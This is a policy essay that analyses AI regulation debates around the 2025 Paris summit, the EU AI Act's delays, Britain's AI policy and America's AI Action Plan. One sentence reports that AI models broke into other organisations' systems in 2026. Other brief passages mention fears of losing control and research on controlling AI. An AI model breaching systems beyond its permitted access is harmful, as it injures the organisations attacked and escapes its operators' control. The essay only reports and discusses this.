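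### The sabre and the concession

Vance closed by describing a sabre he had held the day before, which once belonged to the Marquis de Lafayette, the French officer who fought in the American Revolution. He said such weapons were dangerous in the wrong hands but tools for "liberty and prosperity in the right hands". If leaders took the wrong approach to AI and chose "to hold ourselves back", he said, they would alter not only GDP or the stock market but also "the very future of the project" that Lafayette and the American founders had begun.

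This is the broadest version of the claim that caution is the danger, because the supposed threat is to a whole political tradition. The sabre comparison covers misuse, since a sabre can hurt people only when somebody swings it, but it leaves out the other worry at Bletchley, that an AI system might not do what its owner wants.

Vance conceded that his position did not mean that "all concerns about safety go out the window", but he said that "focus matters" and that leaders should focus now on the opportunity. He thus ranked opportunity above safety as a subject for leaders' attention. He did not say that caution was more dangerous than AI, a claim the priority argument requires.

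Some listeners will have taken Vance to mean that caution about AI is the greater danger. That is a fair reading of his emphasis, because he described in grand terms what would be lost by holding back and described no comparable loss from going ahead too fast. But he did not directly compare the two dangers.

### What Macron, von der Leyen and Modi said

Macron had spent the previous two days promising speed. On 10 February, he told an audience that included entrepreneurs and investors that France would follow a "Notre Dame strategy", referring to the cathedral that reopened five years after the fire of 2019 (Macron, 2025, *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle*). He promised to commit to a clear timeline and deliver (Hallam, 2025, *Macron says France will apply 'Notre Dame strategy' on AI*). Firstpost described the plan as cutting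 red tape to build AI infrastructure.

Macron's demands went beyond cutting red tape for construction, which leaves AI safety rules untouched. According to the encyclopedia article on the summit, he complained that Europe moved too slowly for investors, and he wanted the EU to make its rules simpler and "resynchronize" with other countries. He told the audience that the event was "a wake-up call for our European strategy", as quoted in French Tech Journal's *President Macron*.

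Macron combined the cost argument with part of the race argument, since he wanted to simplify rules because Europe was behind. He did not call rules a threat, and the next day he defended them. "We need these rules for AI to move forward," he said shortly after Vance had spoken, according to Oman Observer's *AI development 'needs rules', says Macron*, which called the remark an apparent rebuff to the vice president. He thought rules would help earn the trust that AI needed to spread. He had asked for simpler rules one day and more international ones the next. The two requests are compatible, but he did not say which existing rules Europe should simplify.

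In the official text of her speech, *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit* (2025), von der Leyen denied that Europe had already lost to the US and China, because the "AI race is far from over". She thought Europe's best chance was to use AI in industry. She defended the AI Act with a version of the patchwork argument, saying that it gave 450 million people one set of safety rules "instead of 27 different national regulations". But American opponents of state AI laws use the same reasoning to stop states from regulating.

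"Safety is in the interest of business," she added, but "we have to cut red tape. And we will." She was making only the cost argument. DW noted that the words "rules" and "regulations" came up only once and that she talked mostly about innovation and investment. She said some people expected models to approach human reasoning within a year, and she used this as a reason for Europe to hurry.

Modi gave risk the most attention. In the text released by his office, PMO India, he began by saying that an AI app asked to draw someone writing with their left hand will probably draw them using their right, because most of the pictures in its training data show right-handed writers. He also mentioned cybersecurity, disinformation, deepfakes, lost jobs and AI's energy use, and called for "collective global efforts to establish governance and standards" that would address risks and build trust.

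He presented governance and innovation as compatible, saying that governance was also about promoting innovation and giving poorer countries access to computing power, talent and data. He did not mention simplification.

Modi's view on jobs was close to that of Vance, who praised him for it, though Modi said only that technology changes the nature of work and that governments would need to retrain people. He raised the possibility of machines more intelligent than humans and responded in one sentence that only humans hold the key to their own future. This was a hope, and it did not explain how people would keep control of such machines.

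### The money

Leaders announced several large sums around the summit, and most of the money was private.

| Announcement | Sum | Source of the money |
|---|---|---|
| Macron's plan for France | €109 billion over the next few years | Private companies |
| European AI Champions Initiative | €150 billion | Providers, investors and industry |
| InvestAI | €50 billion, to bring the European total to €200 billion | An EU initiative adding to the private pledges |
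| Twelve "AI factories" | €10 billion | Public investment in supercomputers for start-ups and scientists |
| Current AI | $400 million | A public-private partnership for AI that serves the public |

The European total includes a €20 billion fund for "gigafactories", very large computing centres for training very large models, according to the European Commission's *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (2025). The French and European figures both count promises from private investors, so they may overlap and can't safely be added together.

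Macron said his €109 billion was the equivalent for France of Stargate, the American data centre project Trump had announced in January (Piquard, *IA : avec l’annonce de « 109 milliards d’euros d’investissements » privés*). Stargate's backers planned to invest at least $500 billion, according to Managers, a Tunisian business magazine. America has about five times as many people as France, so the two sums are similar per head.

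Vance had said that overregulation could kill the industry, but companies were promising to invest at least €150 billion in a bloc that had already passed the AI Act. That weakens his claim a little. However, a company may promise more in front of a president than it later invests, and the figures cannot show how much more it would have promised under lighter rules.

### The joint statement

The Prime Minister of Canada's (2025) copy of the leaders' *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* lists 60 signatories: 58 states, the European Union and the African Union Commission. China, India, Japan, Germany and Canada signed. Climate Action's *Leaders from government, business and international organisations* gives a total of 63, probably because some countries signed later.

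The signatories set six priorities: widening access to AI; keeping it open, ethical, safe and trustworthy; encouraging innovation while avoiding market concentration; improving the future of work; making AI environmentally sustainable; and coordinating its governance internationally. They launched a platform for public interest AI and a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs. They also discussed AI's energy use, for the first time at one of these summits.

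The signatories mentioned safety several times but said little about it. They wrote that the benefits of AI depend on "advancing Trust and Safety", commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits, and noted the voluntary commitments companies had made there, but added no new ones. They used the word "risks" once, in a promise to keep addressing "the risks of AI to information integrity". They did not mention cybersecurity or biotechnology, two of the particular concerns at Bletchley.

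The statement does not argue that caution is dangerous either. It never describes regulation as a threat, and one of its six priorities is closer cooperation on governance. The signatories had, however, stopped emphasising the worst risks.

### Why the United States and Britain did not sign

The United States gave no official reason for not signing the summit statement, according to Agence Europe's *AI summit in Paris leads to an international framework in progress*. Some passages would have been hard to reconcile with Vance's speech. He had just complained about governments that police misinformation, and the signatories promised more work on information integrity. He had also warned against partnership with authoritarian regimes, and China signed. These possible motives are guesses that the administration did not confirm.

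A government spokesperson said Britain had not signed because the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal sufficiently with harder questions about national security. Both criticisms are accurate. The signatories mostly took note of existing governance efforts and promised to align them, and the text does not contain the phrase "national security".

Britain therefore objected that the text contained too little about the dangers of AI, at least on security, while Vance thought governments worried about them too much. Headlines that grouped the two countries together as non-signatories obscured this difference. Even so, Britain, which had hosted the first summit, declined to join 58 other states in signing, and its AI policy was changing at the time.

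### Reactions

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity". In a written statement quoted by Adamson, he said the next one should focus on the need for democracies to keep the lead, the risks of AI and the economic changes fast approaching. The first of these is a form of the race argument, which Vance used against caution, but Amodei evidently thought a country could try to stay ahead and also take the risks seriously.

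Governments at Bletchley had asked Yoshua Bengio to lead a report on the state of the science. It came out on 29 January, less than two weeks before the summit, but the joint statement does not mention it. Bengio said the science showed major risks, on a timescale that required leaders to take them much more seriously, and that the summit had missed its chance to do so.

Admiral Pierre Vandier, the NATO commander who oversees the alliance's modernisation, said that people would eventually need a means of controlling AI, "or else we will lose control of everything" (Lincoln Daily News, *JD Vance rails against 'excessive regulation' of AI at Paris summit*, 2025). His job is to bring new technology into armed forces, so his warning is unlikely to come from a dislike of it.

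Vance's defenders replied that the earlier summits had been lopsided. Richards, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, called the speech a "much-needed paradigm shift" because the British and Korean summits had focused on safety and leaders now needed to talk about opportunity. The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praises his rejection of "risk-averse" and "precautionary principle-oriented regulation", meaning rules that restrict a technology before anyone has shown that it does harm.

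They were right about the emphasis, since most of the Bletchley Declaration is about risk. But governments had not ignored the benefits at Bletchley, and in Seoul they gave innovation equal prominence. Leaders also had many other places to discuss opportunity. The Paris signatories looked forward to the World AI Conference and the AI for Good summit later that year. The Bletchley series was unusual because it had been set up to discuss the gravest risks.

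India hosted the next summit in New Delhi in February 2026 and called it the AI Impact Summit. Macron remarked on the change of name in his speech there, according to Digital Watch's *Keynote-HE Emmanuel Macron*. The organisers made "Safe and Trusted AI" one of seven themes, alongside others such as economic growth and access to computing power, so safety had about the same place on the agenda as it had in Paris.

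## How the EU and Britain moved towards competitiveness

When Vance spoke in Paris, the United States led in AI and feared losing its lead. European politicians had been making similar complaints since 2023, but they thought Europe was already far behind. The European Union passed a broad AI law anyway and later postponed part of it. Britain, which left the EU in 2020, has no such law, and a bill that the Labour Party promised in 2024 has still not appeared.

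### The dispute over foundation models

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. The proposal sorted AI by use, banning a few practices and setting strict duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or helps run a power grid. After ChatGPT showed that one model could serve thousands of uses, the European Parliament added duties for the developers of foundation models, the large models on which other companies build products.

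In November 2023, as negotiations neared their end, the governments of France, Germany and Italy objected and called for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", according to Inquirer Technology's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023). The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation* explains that signing a code would be voluntary, but a signed code would be binding, with no sanctions at first. Companies that care least about safety are the least likely to sign a voluntary code.

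The three governments argued that the risks lay in how people applied AI, not in the technology itself. Andrew Ng later made the same argument in the fight over SB 1047. France and Germany also had companies to protect. Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany were among the few European firms developing such models, and both wanted lighter rules. On 28 November a group of AI experts warned the German government that a weakened or failed Act would be "a historic failure".

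The three governments lost most of the argument. The deal that negotiators reached on 8 December requires every developer of a general-purpose model to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in SB 1047, count as posing "systemic risk" unless the developer shows otherwise. Their developers must also test for dangers, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The deal kept the idea of a code in a different form. Developers can follow an official code of practice to show that they comply, but they must meet the duties whether or not they sign it.

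President Macron attacked the deal three days later in Toulouse. If Europe regulated faster and harder than its competitors, he said, "we will regulate things that we will no longer produce or invent". He described France as level with Britain, which had no such rules, and both as far behind the United States and China. This was the danger argument, because he predicted that Europe would lose the industry, and also the race argument, made by the leader of a country that was behind.

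France was behind in the AI race, so it could argue only that regulation would make catching up harder. The AI Act also covers American and Chinese developers that sell in the EU, so it doesn't obviously favour OpenAI over Mistral. Macron could have replied that Mistral has fewer lawyers and depends more on European customers, which is a fair version of the argument that regulation favours incumbents. France eventually accepted the law. EU governments approved it unanimously in February 2024, and it entered into force on 1 August.

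### The Draghi report

In September 2023 von der Leyen asked Mario Draghi for his personal view of Europe's economic future, according to the European Commission's *The future of European competitiveness*. Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and former head of the European Central Bank, published his report on 9 September 2024. HSF Kramer's *Draghi Report makes wide ranging recommendations to boost European competitiveness* gives his main figure as €750–800 billion of investment a year, or about 4–5% of the EU's GDP. Without it, he warned, Europe could face a slow and agonising decline. The sum covers clean energy and defence as well as digital technology, so it doesn't measure the cost of AI rules.

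In *The future of European competitiveness*, Draghi (2024) wrote that about 70% of foundation models since 2017 came from the United States, and that close to 30% of Europe's "unicorns", start-ups worth more than $1 billion, moved their headquarters abroad between 2008 and 2021. These figures show that Europe is behind, but not that AI rules are the cause, since the start-ups left before the EU had any AI rules.

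Draghi's written criticism of the AI rules was moderate. heise online's *Draghi competition report* notes that he praised the ambitions behind the AI Act and the GDPR but thought that "their complexity and the risk of overlaps and inconsistencies" could hold back European industry. He wanted a compromise between protecting rights and encouraging investment, which is close to the standard cost argument. His evidence was better for the GDPR than for the AI Act, because economists had measured the GDPR's effect on investment, while the AI Act had been in force for less than six weeks.

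Draghi was blunter in person. He said of the two laws, "we are self-destructing, we are killing our companies", according to ANSA (2024). The headline of Table.Media's *Draghi on EU digital policy* (2024) has him saying "small businesses" instead of "companies", so his exact words are uncertain, but in either version he is arguing that the laws are the danger. He spoke as von der Leyen's special adviser and had no power to change the law.

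Mario Draghi told a Commission conference on 16 September 2025 that Europe was in "an even more difficult situation" than a year earlier, according to Agence Europe's *Mario Draghi reiterates his call for acceleration of investment and simplification*. At the same event he asked the EU to pause the AI Act's next stage, the duties on high-risk systems, until it better understood the drawbacks, but he did not ask for a pause in the rules for general-purpose models.

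### The withdrawn liability directive

On 11 February 2025, the day Vance spoke in Paris, the European Commission adopted a work programme that listed the AI Liability Directive for withdrawal. The Commission had proposed the directive in 2022 to help people sue over harm from AI.

Suppose that hiring software wrongly rejects a job applicant. To win damages for negligence, she would normally have to prove that the company was at fault and that its fault caused the rejection, which is difficult when she cannot see how the software works. The directive would have let a court order the company to disclose evidence about a high-risk system. If she then proved that the company had broken a relevant duty, and that the breach had probably affected the result, the court could have presumed the causal link unless the company disproved it.

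The Commission said it was withdrawing the liability directive because it saw no prospect of agreement among lawmakers. Axel Voss, the German conservative who was steering the directive through the European Parliament, blamed industry lobbyists and said the withdrawal would leave a "Wild West" that benefited only large technology companies. The timing is weak evidence that Vance's speech influenced the decision, because officials prepare work programmes over months and Vance did not mention liability.

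Some protection remains under a revised EU law on defective products, which applies from 9 December 2026 and covers software, including AI. The law compensates victims for death, injury, damaged property and lost data without requiring them to prove negligence, but it doesn't cover discrimination. The rejected applicant would therefore have to rely on the AI Act's complaint procedures and her own country's laws. Philipp Hacker, a law professor who assessed the withdrawn directive for the Parliament in 2024, had recommended broadening it into a regulation covering software in general.

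The Commission did not describe liability as a threat to Europe, so the withdrawal is an example of an official body removing a protection without arguing that caution is the real danger.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

In July 2025 more than 40 European chief executives, including those of Airbus and Mistral, asked the Commission to pause the AI Act's main duties for two years. A Commission spokesman said there would be no pause. On 19 November, two months after Draghi's speech, the Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed a delay. An omnibus is a single law that amends several others.

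The European Commission's reasons were mostly practical. Many countries had not yet chosen the authorities that would enforce the Act, and the technical standards for complying with it were late. The Commission wrote that such delays risked "significantly increasing the compliance costs" and "slowing down innovation". It first wanted to tie the start of the high-risk duties to the arrival of the standards. Lawmakers preferred fixed dates and set them in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the largest group of high-risk duties would have begun.

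| Subject | Before | Now |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems in fields such as hiring, education, credit and policing | Duties from 2 August 2026 | Duties from 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | Duties from 2 August 2027 | Duties from 2 August 2028 |
| Watermarks on AI-generated content | From 2 August 2026 | From 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market, no change for new ones |
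| Staff knowledge of AI | Companies had to ensure a sufficient level | Companies must take measures to support it |
| Banned practices | Eight | Ten, with the new bans from 2 December 2026 |
| General-purpose models | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | Same dates, wider supervision |

The law also relaxed some duties permanently. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, AI that only assists users or improves performance no longer counts automatically as a safety component if its failure would not endanger anyone. That takes some products out of the high-risk group. Small and medium-sized companies get simpler paperwork and lower penalties. Machinery has moved to a separate list, and further legislation must set its AI rules.

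Other changes made the Act stricter. The two new bans cover AI that generates child sexual abuse material and AI that makes intimate images of real people without their consent. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists an expanded enforcement role for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, among the eight most important changes. The office can now also oversee some systems that model developers build on their own models, as well as AI inside very large online platforms and search engines.

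The Omnibus did not change the Act's rules for general-purpose models, which the three governments had resisted in 2023. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of these models, test the models itself, order a developer to reduce a serious risk, and restrict or withdraw a model. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, far more than California can charge for a violation of SB 53. Developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

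The EU postponed the rules for AI in offices, schools and police stations, while its powers over the most capable models began on time. European officials who believed that caution about frontier models was the real danger would have postponed those powers and kept the other rules on schedule.

### Whether simplification weakened protection

In November 2025, 127 civil society organisations and trade unions wrote that the Commission's plans would be "the biggest rollback of digital fundamental rights in EU history". They were criticising a wider package that would also change the GDPR and the rules on tracking people online. White & Case notes that those other changes are still under negotiation. The groups' most serious charge therefore concerns proposals that may never become law.

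Their case against the AI part was weaker but had some merit. People lost protections that were about to begin, and employers can use hiring software that has not gone through the Act's checks for 16 months longer. The Act also generally exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before its duties begin, unless their makers later change the design significantly or public authorities use them. Each month of delay therefore adds products that may never have to comply.

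Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, replied that the Commission was cutting red tape while "making sure that fundamental rights of users remain fully protected". A better defence, and a good argument for some delay, is that without standards or inspectors the duties would have protected nobody and left companies paying lawyers to guess what the law meant. But national governments were responsible for appointing the inspectors, and they helped create the reason for the delay by missing their deadlines.

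In its official texts, the Commission limited its argument to costs, delays and proportionality, and treated the AI Act's safety aims as worth keeping. Macron and Draghi went further in speeches, predicting that an industry would be lost and companies would die. Neither claimed that Europe had more to fear from caution than from AI.

### Britain's decision to wait

Britain, by contrast, had no AI law to simplify. In March 2023 Rishi Sunak's Conservative government published a white paper (a statement of planned policy), *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. It asked existing regulators, such as those for medicines and data protection, to apply five principles: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and a way to contest decisions. Ministers chose not to give the principles legal force at first, because they thought rigid rules could hold back innovation and would soon be out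 of date.

Sunak defended the policy on 26 October 2023, a week before the Bletchley summit. "The UK's answer is not to rush to regulate," he said, and asked how a government could write sensible laws for something it did not yet understand. In the same speech he warned that AI might help terrorists make weapons and that, in the most unlikely and extreme cases, humanity could lose control of it. He then announced the AI Safety Institute. Although he worried about bad laws, the dangers he described were those of AI.

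In Britain, the closest thing to the claim that AI caution is the real danger came from Parliament. On 2 February 2024, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee published a report on large language models, the systems behind chatbots. The committee thought the government had become too focused on a narrow view of AI safety. It warned that unless Britain shifted its attention towards opportunities and nearer-term risks, the country would fall behind competitors, lose international influence and come to depend on foreign technology companies.

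They still supported oversight, however. Lewis Silkin's *UK regulation of AI and large language models* (2024) quotes their call for standards and "common auditing methods at pace", partly so that regulators could do their job. They also worried that large companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. The government responded to the white paper consultation four days later. It promised money for regulators and research, and accepted that every country would eventually need legislation.

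### From safety to security

Keir Starmer's Labour government, elected in July 2024, published the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* on 13 January 2025 and said it would act on all 50 recommendations. The technology investor Matt Clifford, who wrote the plan, recommended expanding public computing power at least 20-fold by 2030 and creating zones where data centres could get planning permission and electricity faster. He also advised ministers to keep the existing approach to regulation, which he regarded as an advantage over stricter countries, and to keep funding the AI Safety Institute.

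A witness told Parliament's human rights committee that the government's public position was "uncritical and deregulatory", according to the transcript, and complained that the plan did little about risks and did not mention human rights. "Deregulatory" overstates it, since Britain had few AI rules to remove, but the complaint about the plan's emphasis is fair.

On 14 February Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed the institute the AI Security Institute. He said it would focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child abuse, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. It also gained a criminal misuse team, run jointly with the interior ministry. Kyle presented the change as part of a plan for economic growth, but said the institute's work would not change.

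The announcement came three days after Vance's speech, and the American administration disliked official work on bias and misinformation. This suggests that Britain may have been following Washington, but the timing alone does not show it. The institute remained interested in the worst outcomes after the name change. In a November 2026 letter to the prime minister, it said that AI "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control" it (reproduced in part in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*).

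In these policies, ministers under both Sunak and Starmer treated early regulation as a burden on a promising industry but did not call it a threat to the country.

### The missing frontier AI bill

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies" that develop the most powerful models, as quoted in Hansen's *Burnham, neoliberalism and AI*. In the King's Speech that July, in which the monarch reads out the government's plans for legislation, the government promised only to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation", according to Computer Weekly's opinion piece *The upcoming King's Speech* (2026). The piece reported no bill and no consultation 20 months later.

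The next King's Speech, in May 2026, also had no AI bill, but it included a Regulating for Growth Bill, with "sandboxes" in which companies can test products under controlled conditions. Officials said in notes quoted by Mondaq's *King's Speech 2026* (2026) that the sandboxes were for sectors where existing rules "currently slow innovation".

Ministers changed their tone after AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems that summer. "We will legislate wherever necessary," said Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, on 12 October (Narayan 2026, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*). Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI and society, told ITPro that the speech contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers" (*UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*).

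A week later the government did table an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give it power to learn how AI-related security incidents happen and prevent repeats, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, argued that the amendment would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. If she is right, the bill could do part of what a frontier AI law would do. But the details depend on later regulations, and Parliament had not passed the bill by the end of November.

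On 30 November Andy Burnham, who had succeeded Starmer as prime minister, told senior MPs that AI was close to being able to improve itself without people. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) quotes him as saying that the world was "approaching a dangerous tipping point". He called for human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers and the use of AI for good. He wants the G20 to agree on these principles in a "Manchester Compact" in November 2027. He also credited Sunak, a Conservative, with founding the institute whose advice he was following.

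British officials were again calling AI itself the danger, as they had at Bletchley, but Britain's laws had changed much less than its language. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham, when asked about an AI bill, indicated that international principles should come first, although he accepted that governments might have to act before the 2027 summit. Narayan had given the best reason for this order in October, when he said that the open release of capable models made it impossible for Britain to be "an isolated island". But most leading developers want British customers, and the EU already regulates them on its own. Business Quarter reported on 2 December that the government had set no timetable for a bill.

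## America's AI Action Plan and its use since

In January 2025 Trump told his advisers to write an AI action plan, which turned his administration's complaint about caution into a list of tasks for federal agencies. The White House published it on 23 July, four months before the European Commission proposed delaying parts of the AI Act. Officials used the introduction and opening chapter mainly to attack regulation. In later passages they called for research on controlling AI, tests for dangerous abilities and tighter export limits. The administration has since acted on both its opposition to regulation and these proposals, and by October 2026 one White House body reportedly had the job of both studying AI's risks and preventing overregulation.

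### How the White House made the plan

In Paris on 11 February, 19 days after Trump ordered the plan, Vance promised one that "avoids an overly precautionary regulatory regime" and lets all Americans benefit from AI, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). The administration had therefore settled its view of regulation months before the plan appeared, though Andrews mentions extensive public comment from academia, civil society and industry.

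The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) developed the text. According to Wikipedia's *AI Action Plan*, the main staff drafter was Dean Ball, then a senior adviser there. Ball had taken part in the debate over California's SB 1047, when he worried that rules about uses of AI would burden ordinary businesses. His involvement links that debate to federal policy, but his earlier views do not show where any particular passage came from.

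Three officials signed the introduction: Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser; David Sacks, his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency; and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and acting national security adviser. Trump's team launched the plan at "Winning the AI Race", an event hosted by the Hill and Valley Forum, which brings technology investors together with politicians, and All-In, a podcast that Sacks co-hosted.

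### What companies had already asked for

The plan includes measures similar to many that several companies had publicly called for during the dispute over SB 1047 and at the Paris summit.

| Earlier request | Who made it | What the plan contains |
|---|---|---|
| One set of federal rules in place of differing state laws | OpenAI, 2024 | Pressure on states through federal funding, but no federal standard |
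| National security agencies to handle weapons risks | OpenAI, 2024 | Federal tests of frontier models for cyber and weapons risks |
| No licensing that shuts out start-ups and open-source developers | Marc Andreessen, 2023 | No licensing, encouragement for open models and easier access to computing power |
| Attention to democracies' lead, AI's risks and economic change | Dario Amodei of Anthropic, 2025 | Export controls, model evaluations and a research hub on jobs |

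OpenAI got less than it wanted on state laws. It had asked for federal rules to replace them, but a White House plan can't do that on its own. Andreessen's side did better. The White House wrote that the choice between an open and a closed release is "fundamentally up to the developer". It also wanted a market in which start-ups and universities could buy computing power in small amounts, as traders buy commodities, without long contracts with the largest cloud companies.

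These matches show that the plan suited the industry, but not that its drafters copied anyone. Open models had other defenders, including Fei-Fei Li and Zoe Lofgren, who both cited them as a reason to oppose SB 1047. Others besides Amodei also wanted to restrict exports to China and test models for dangerous abilities.

### The argument of the introduction

America's AI Action Plan opens with the race argument, comparing the AI contest to the space race and promising an industrial revolution, an information revolution and a renaissance "all at once". It concludes that America must therefore innovate faster than its competitors and remove "unnecessary regulatory barriers". It then quotes Vance's line about paralysis and refers to Biden's "dangerous actions".

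The plan's comparison of AI to the space race is imperfect. The race to the Moon had a finish line, and the government ran the American side of it. AI companies can keep overtaking one another, so a country that falls a few months behind has not necessarily lost. If AI has no finish line, a short delay for testing matters less than the comparison implies. An AI system that could rapidly improve itself might make a small lead permanent, but the White House does not make that argument in the plan.

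The White House also takes a large step from "unnecessary" barriers to paralysis. Calling only for the removal of unnecessary barriers is the cost argument, and few people would disagree with it. The claim of paralysis is part of the danger argument, and the White House gives no example of an AI rule that has paralysed anything. Elsewhere in the plan it describes America as the current global leader in data centres, computing hardware and models, which is hard to reconcile with paralysis.

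After quoting Vance, America's AI Action Plan says that "is why" Trump revoked Biden's policies. Trump had revoked them three weeks before Vance spoke, so the quotation can only illustrate his reason. Two pages later, the White House makes the much milder complaint that Biden's order "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime", meaning that the harmful rules were still to come. That fairly describes an order that mostly required reports, but it doesn't justify calling the order itself dangerous.

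### The shortened quotation

The White House changed Vance's meaning slightly. According to the plan, Vance said that restricting AI development with onerous regulation would benefit incumbents and paralyse the technology. The plan puts "with onerous regulation" outside the quotation marks because the words are the White House's. In Roll Call's transcript, Vance's sentence begins "And to restrict its development now", which covers any restriction. He did attack "excessive regulation" less than a minute later, so the paraphrase is a reasonable summary of his position.

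The change helps the White House make its next point. Vance's wording might have led readers to ask whether Biden's order restricted AI development. It did not, because companies only had to report what they were doing. The paraphrase shifts the question to whether the reporting was onerous, which is easier to argue about.

The White House also left out "now". Vance was talking about restrictions at an early stage, and someone could share his view and still want strict rules once the technology matured. The White House also cut "in this space" after "incumbents", which does not change the meaning. The plan has "would" where Roll Call has "will", but this is probably a difference between transcripts, since the Washington Examiner's *JD Vance praises AI as ‘most promising’ technology seen ‘in generations’* also has "would".

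### "Remove Red Tape and Onerous Regulation"

Under this heading the White House makes five recommendations:

- OSTP should ask businesses and the public which federal regulations hinder AI, and work with agencies to act on the answers.
- The Office of Management and Budget should work with every agency to revise or repeal rules, guidance and agreements that "unnecessarily hinder" AI.
- Agencies that award discretionary money for AI should consider each state's "AI regulatory climate" and limit the money if the state's rules might make it less effective.
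- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting and telephone networks, should evaluate whether state AI rules interfere with its work.
- The administration should review the Federal Trade Commission's AI-related legal actions and try to undo any that "unduly burden" innovation.

The funding condition is the most important for the states. It would affect discretionary money, which officials choose how to distribute, but not payments that a state receives automatically under a formula. Suppose an agency has $50 million for AI tools in public hospitals and two states apply. One requires a doctor to review every diagnosis an AI system suggests. Officials could decide that the tools would save less time there and give the money to the other state.

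California's SB 53 would have no obvious effect on the same grant, because a hospital doesn't train frontier models. Taken literally, the recommendation threatens ordinary rules on health care or hiring more than laws about catastrophic risk. But the White House also wrote more broadly that AI funding should not go to states with "burdensome AI regulations that waste these funds", and in the same sentence promised not to interfere with "prudent laws that are not unduly restrictive to innovation". It defined neither "burdensome" nor "prudent", so state legislators would have had to guess which bills would put federal money at risk.

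If the FCC's review found that a state AI law interfered with the commission's duties under the Communications Act of 1934, companies could argue in court that federal law displaced the state's. The connection seems weak for most AI laws, since they cover products such as chatbots rather than telephone networks. In December 2025 Trump signed a separate order aimed at state AI laws.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) protects consumers from deceptive and unfair business practices. The White House wanted a review of every investigation the FTC had begun under Biden, to make sure none relied on "theories of liability that unduly burden AI innovation". It also wanted a review of final orders, consent decrees and injunctions from finished cases, no matter when they were issued, so a company that had already settled could hope to escape the terms. This goes further than opposing new rules, because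 the FTC enforces general consumer law that applied to businesses long before anyone sold AI products.

The White House made the danger argument in the plan's introduction but was more careful in these recommendations to agencies, most of which rely on the cost argument. It wrote of rules that hinder AI "unnecessarily" or "unduly", which commits officials to weighing each rule's costs against its benefits. The main exception is the statement that AI is "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage". The plan had no legal force of its own.

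The administration did favor one kind of demand on developers. The plan recommends that federal agencies buy large language models only from developers whose systems are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias", and Trump signed an order to that effect the same month. Biden had also used government purchasing to influence companies, though for different purposes. The White House also wanted to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the AI Risk Management Framework, a government guide.

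The plan's passage on slow adoption of AI is in tension with all this. The White House wrote that the main obstacle to benefiting from AI was often the caution of large organisations, especially in health care, and not a lack of good models. It blamed complex regulation, but also distrust and "a lack of clear governance and risk mitigation standards". If hospitals hesitate because nobody has set standards, some rules would speed up adoption. Macron had made a similar argument in Paris when he defended rules as a way to earn trust.

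### The plan's safety and security measures

The White House wrote at the end of the plan's introduction that preventing misuse and watching for unforeseen risks would require "constant vigilance". The later chapters give agencies several such tasks.

The plan acknowledges that researchers often cannot explain why an AI model produced a particular output. The governments at Bletchley had made a similar admission. The plan recommends a research programme on interpretability (the study of how AI models reach their answers), on methods for controlling AI systems and on making them harder to trick. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Pentagon's research arm, would lead it with help from CAISI, the renamed AI Safety Institute. The White House justified this work mostly on military grounds, saying that unpredictable systems are hard to use "where lives are at stake".

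The plan gave CAISI the main role in testing. It would evaluate whether frontier models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, check foreign models for hidden weaknesses, and examine Chinese models for censorship. The White House used the race argument to support testing, reasoning that because American companies lead, the dangers in their models are a preview of what adversaries will soon have.

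The plan relies on companies to cooperate, since CAISI would test models "in partnership with frontier AI developers". Biden's order had required the largest developers to report their test results, but Trump ended that requirement. A company that expected a bad result could decline to take part.

The White House preferred mandatory rules mainly in biosecurity. Laboratories can order custom-made DNA from commercial suppliers, and careful suppliers check who is buying it and whether the sequence belongs to a dangerous pathogen. The plan would require every institution that receives federal money for scientific research to use suppliers that make these checks. The White House asked for enforcement "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". The rule would not cover private laboratories without federal funding, which is a serious gap, but it is much stricter than anything the plan contains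 for AI developers.

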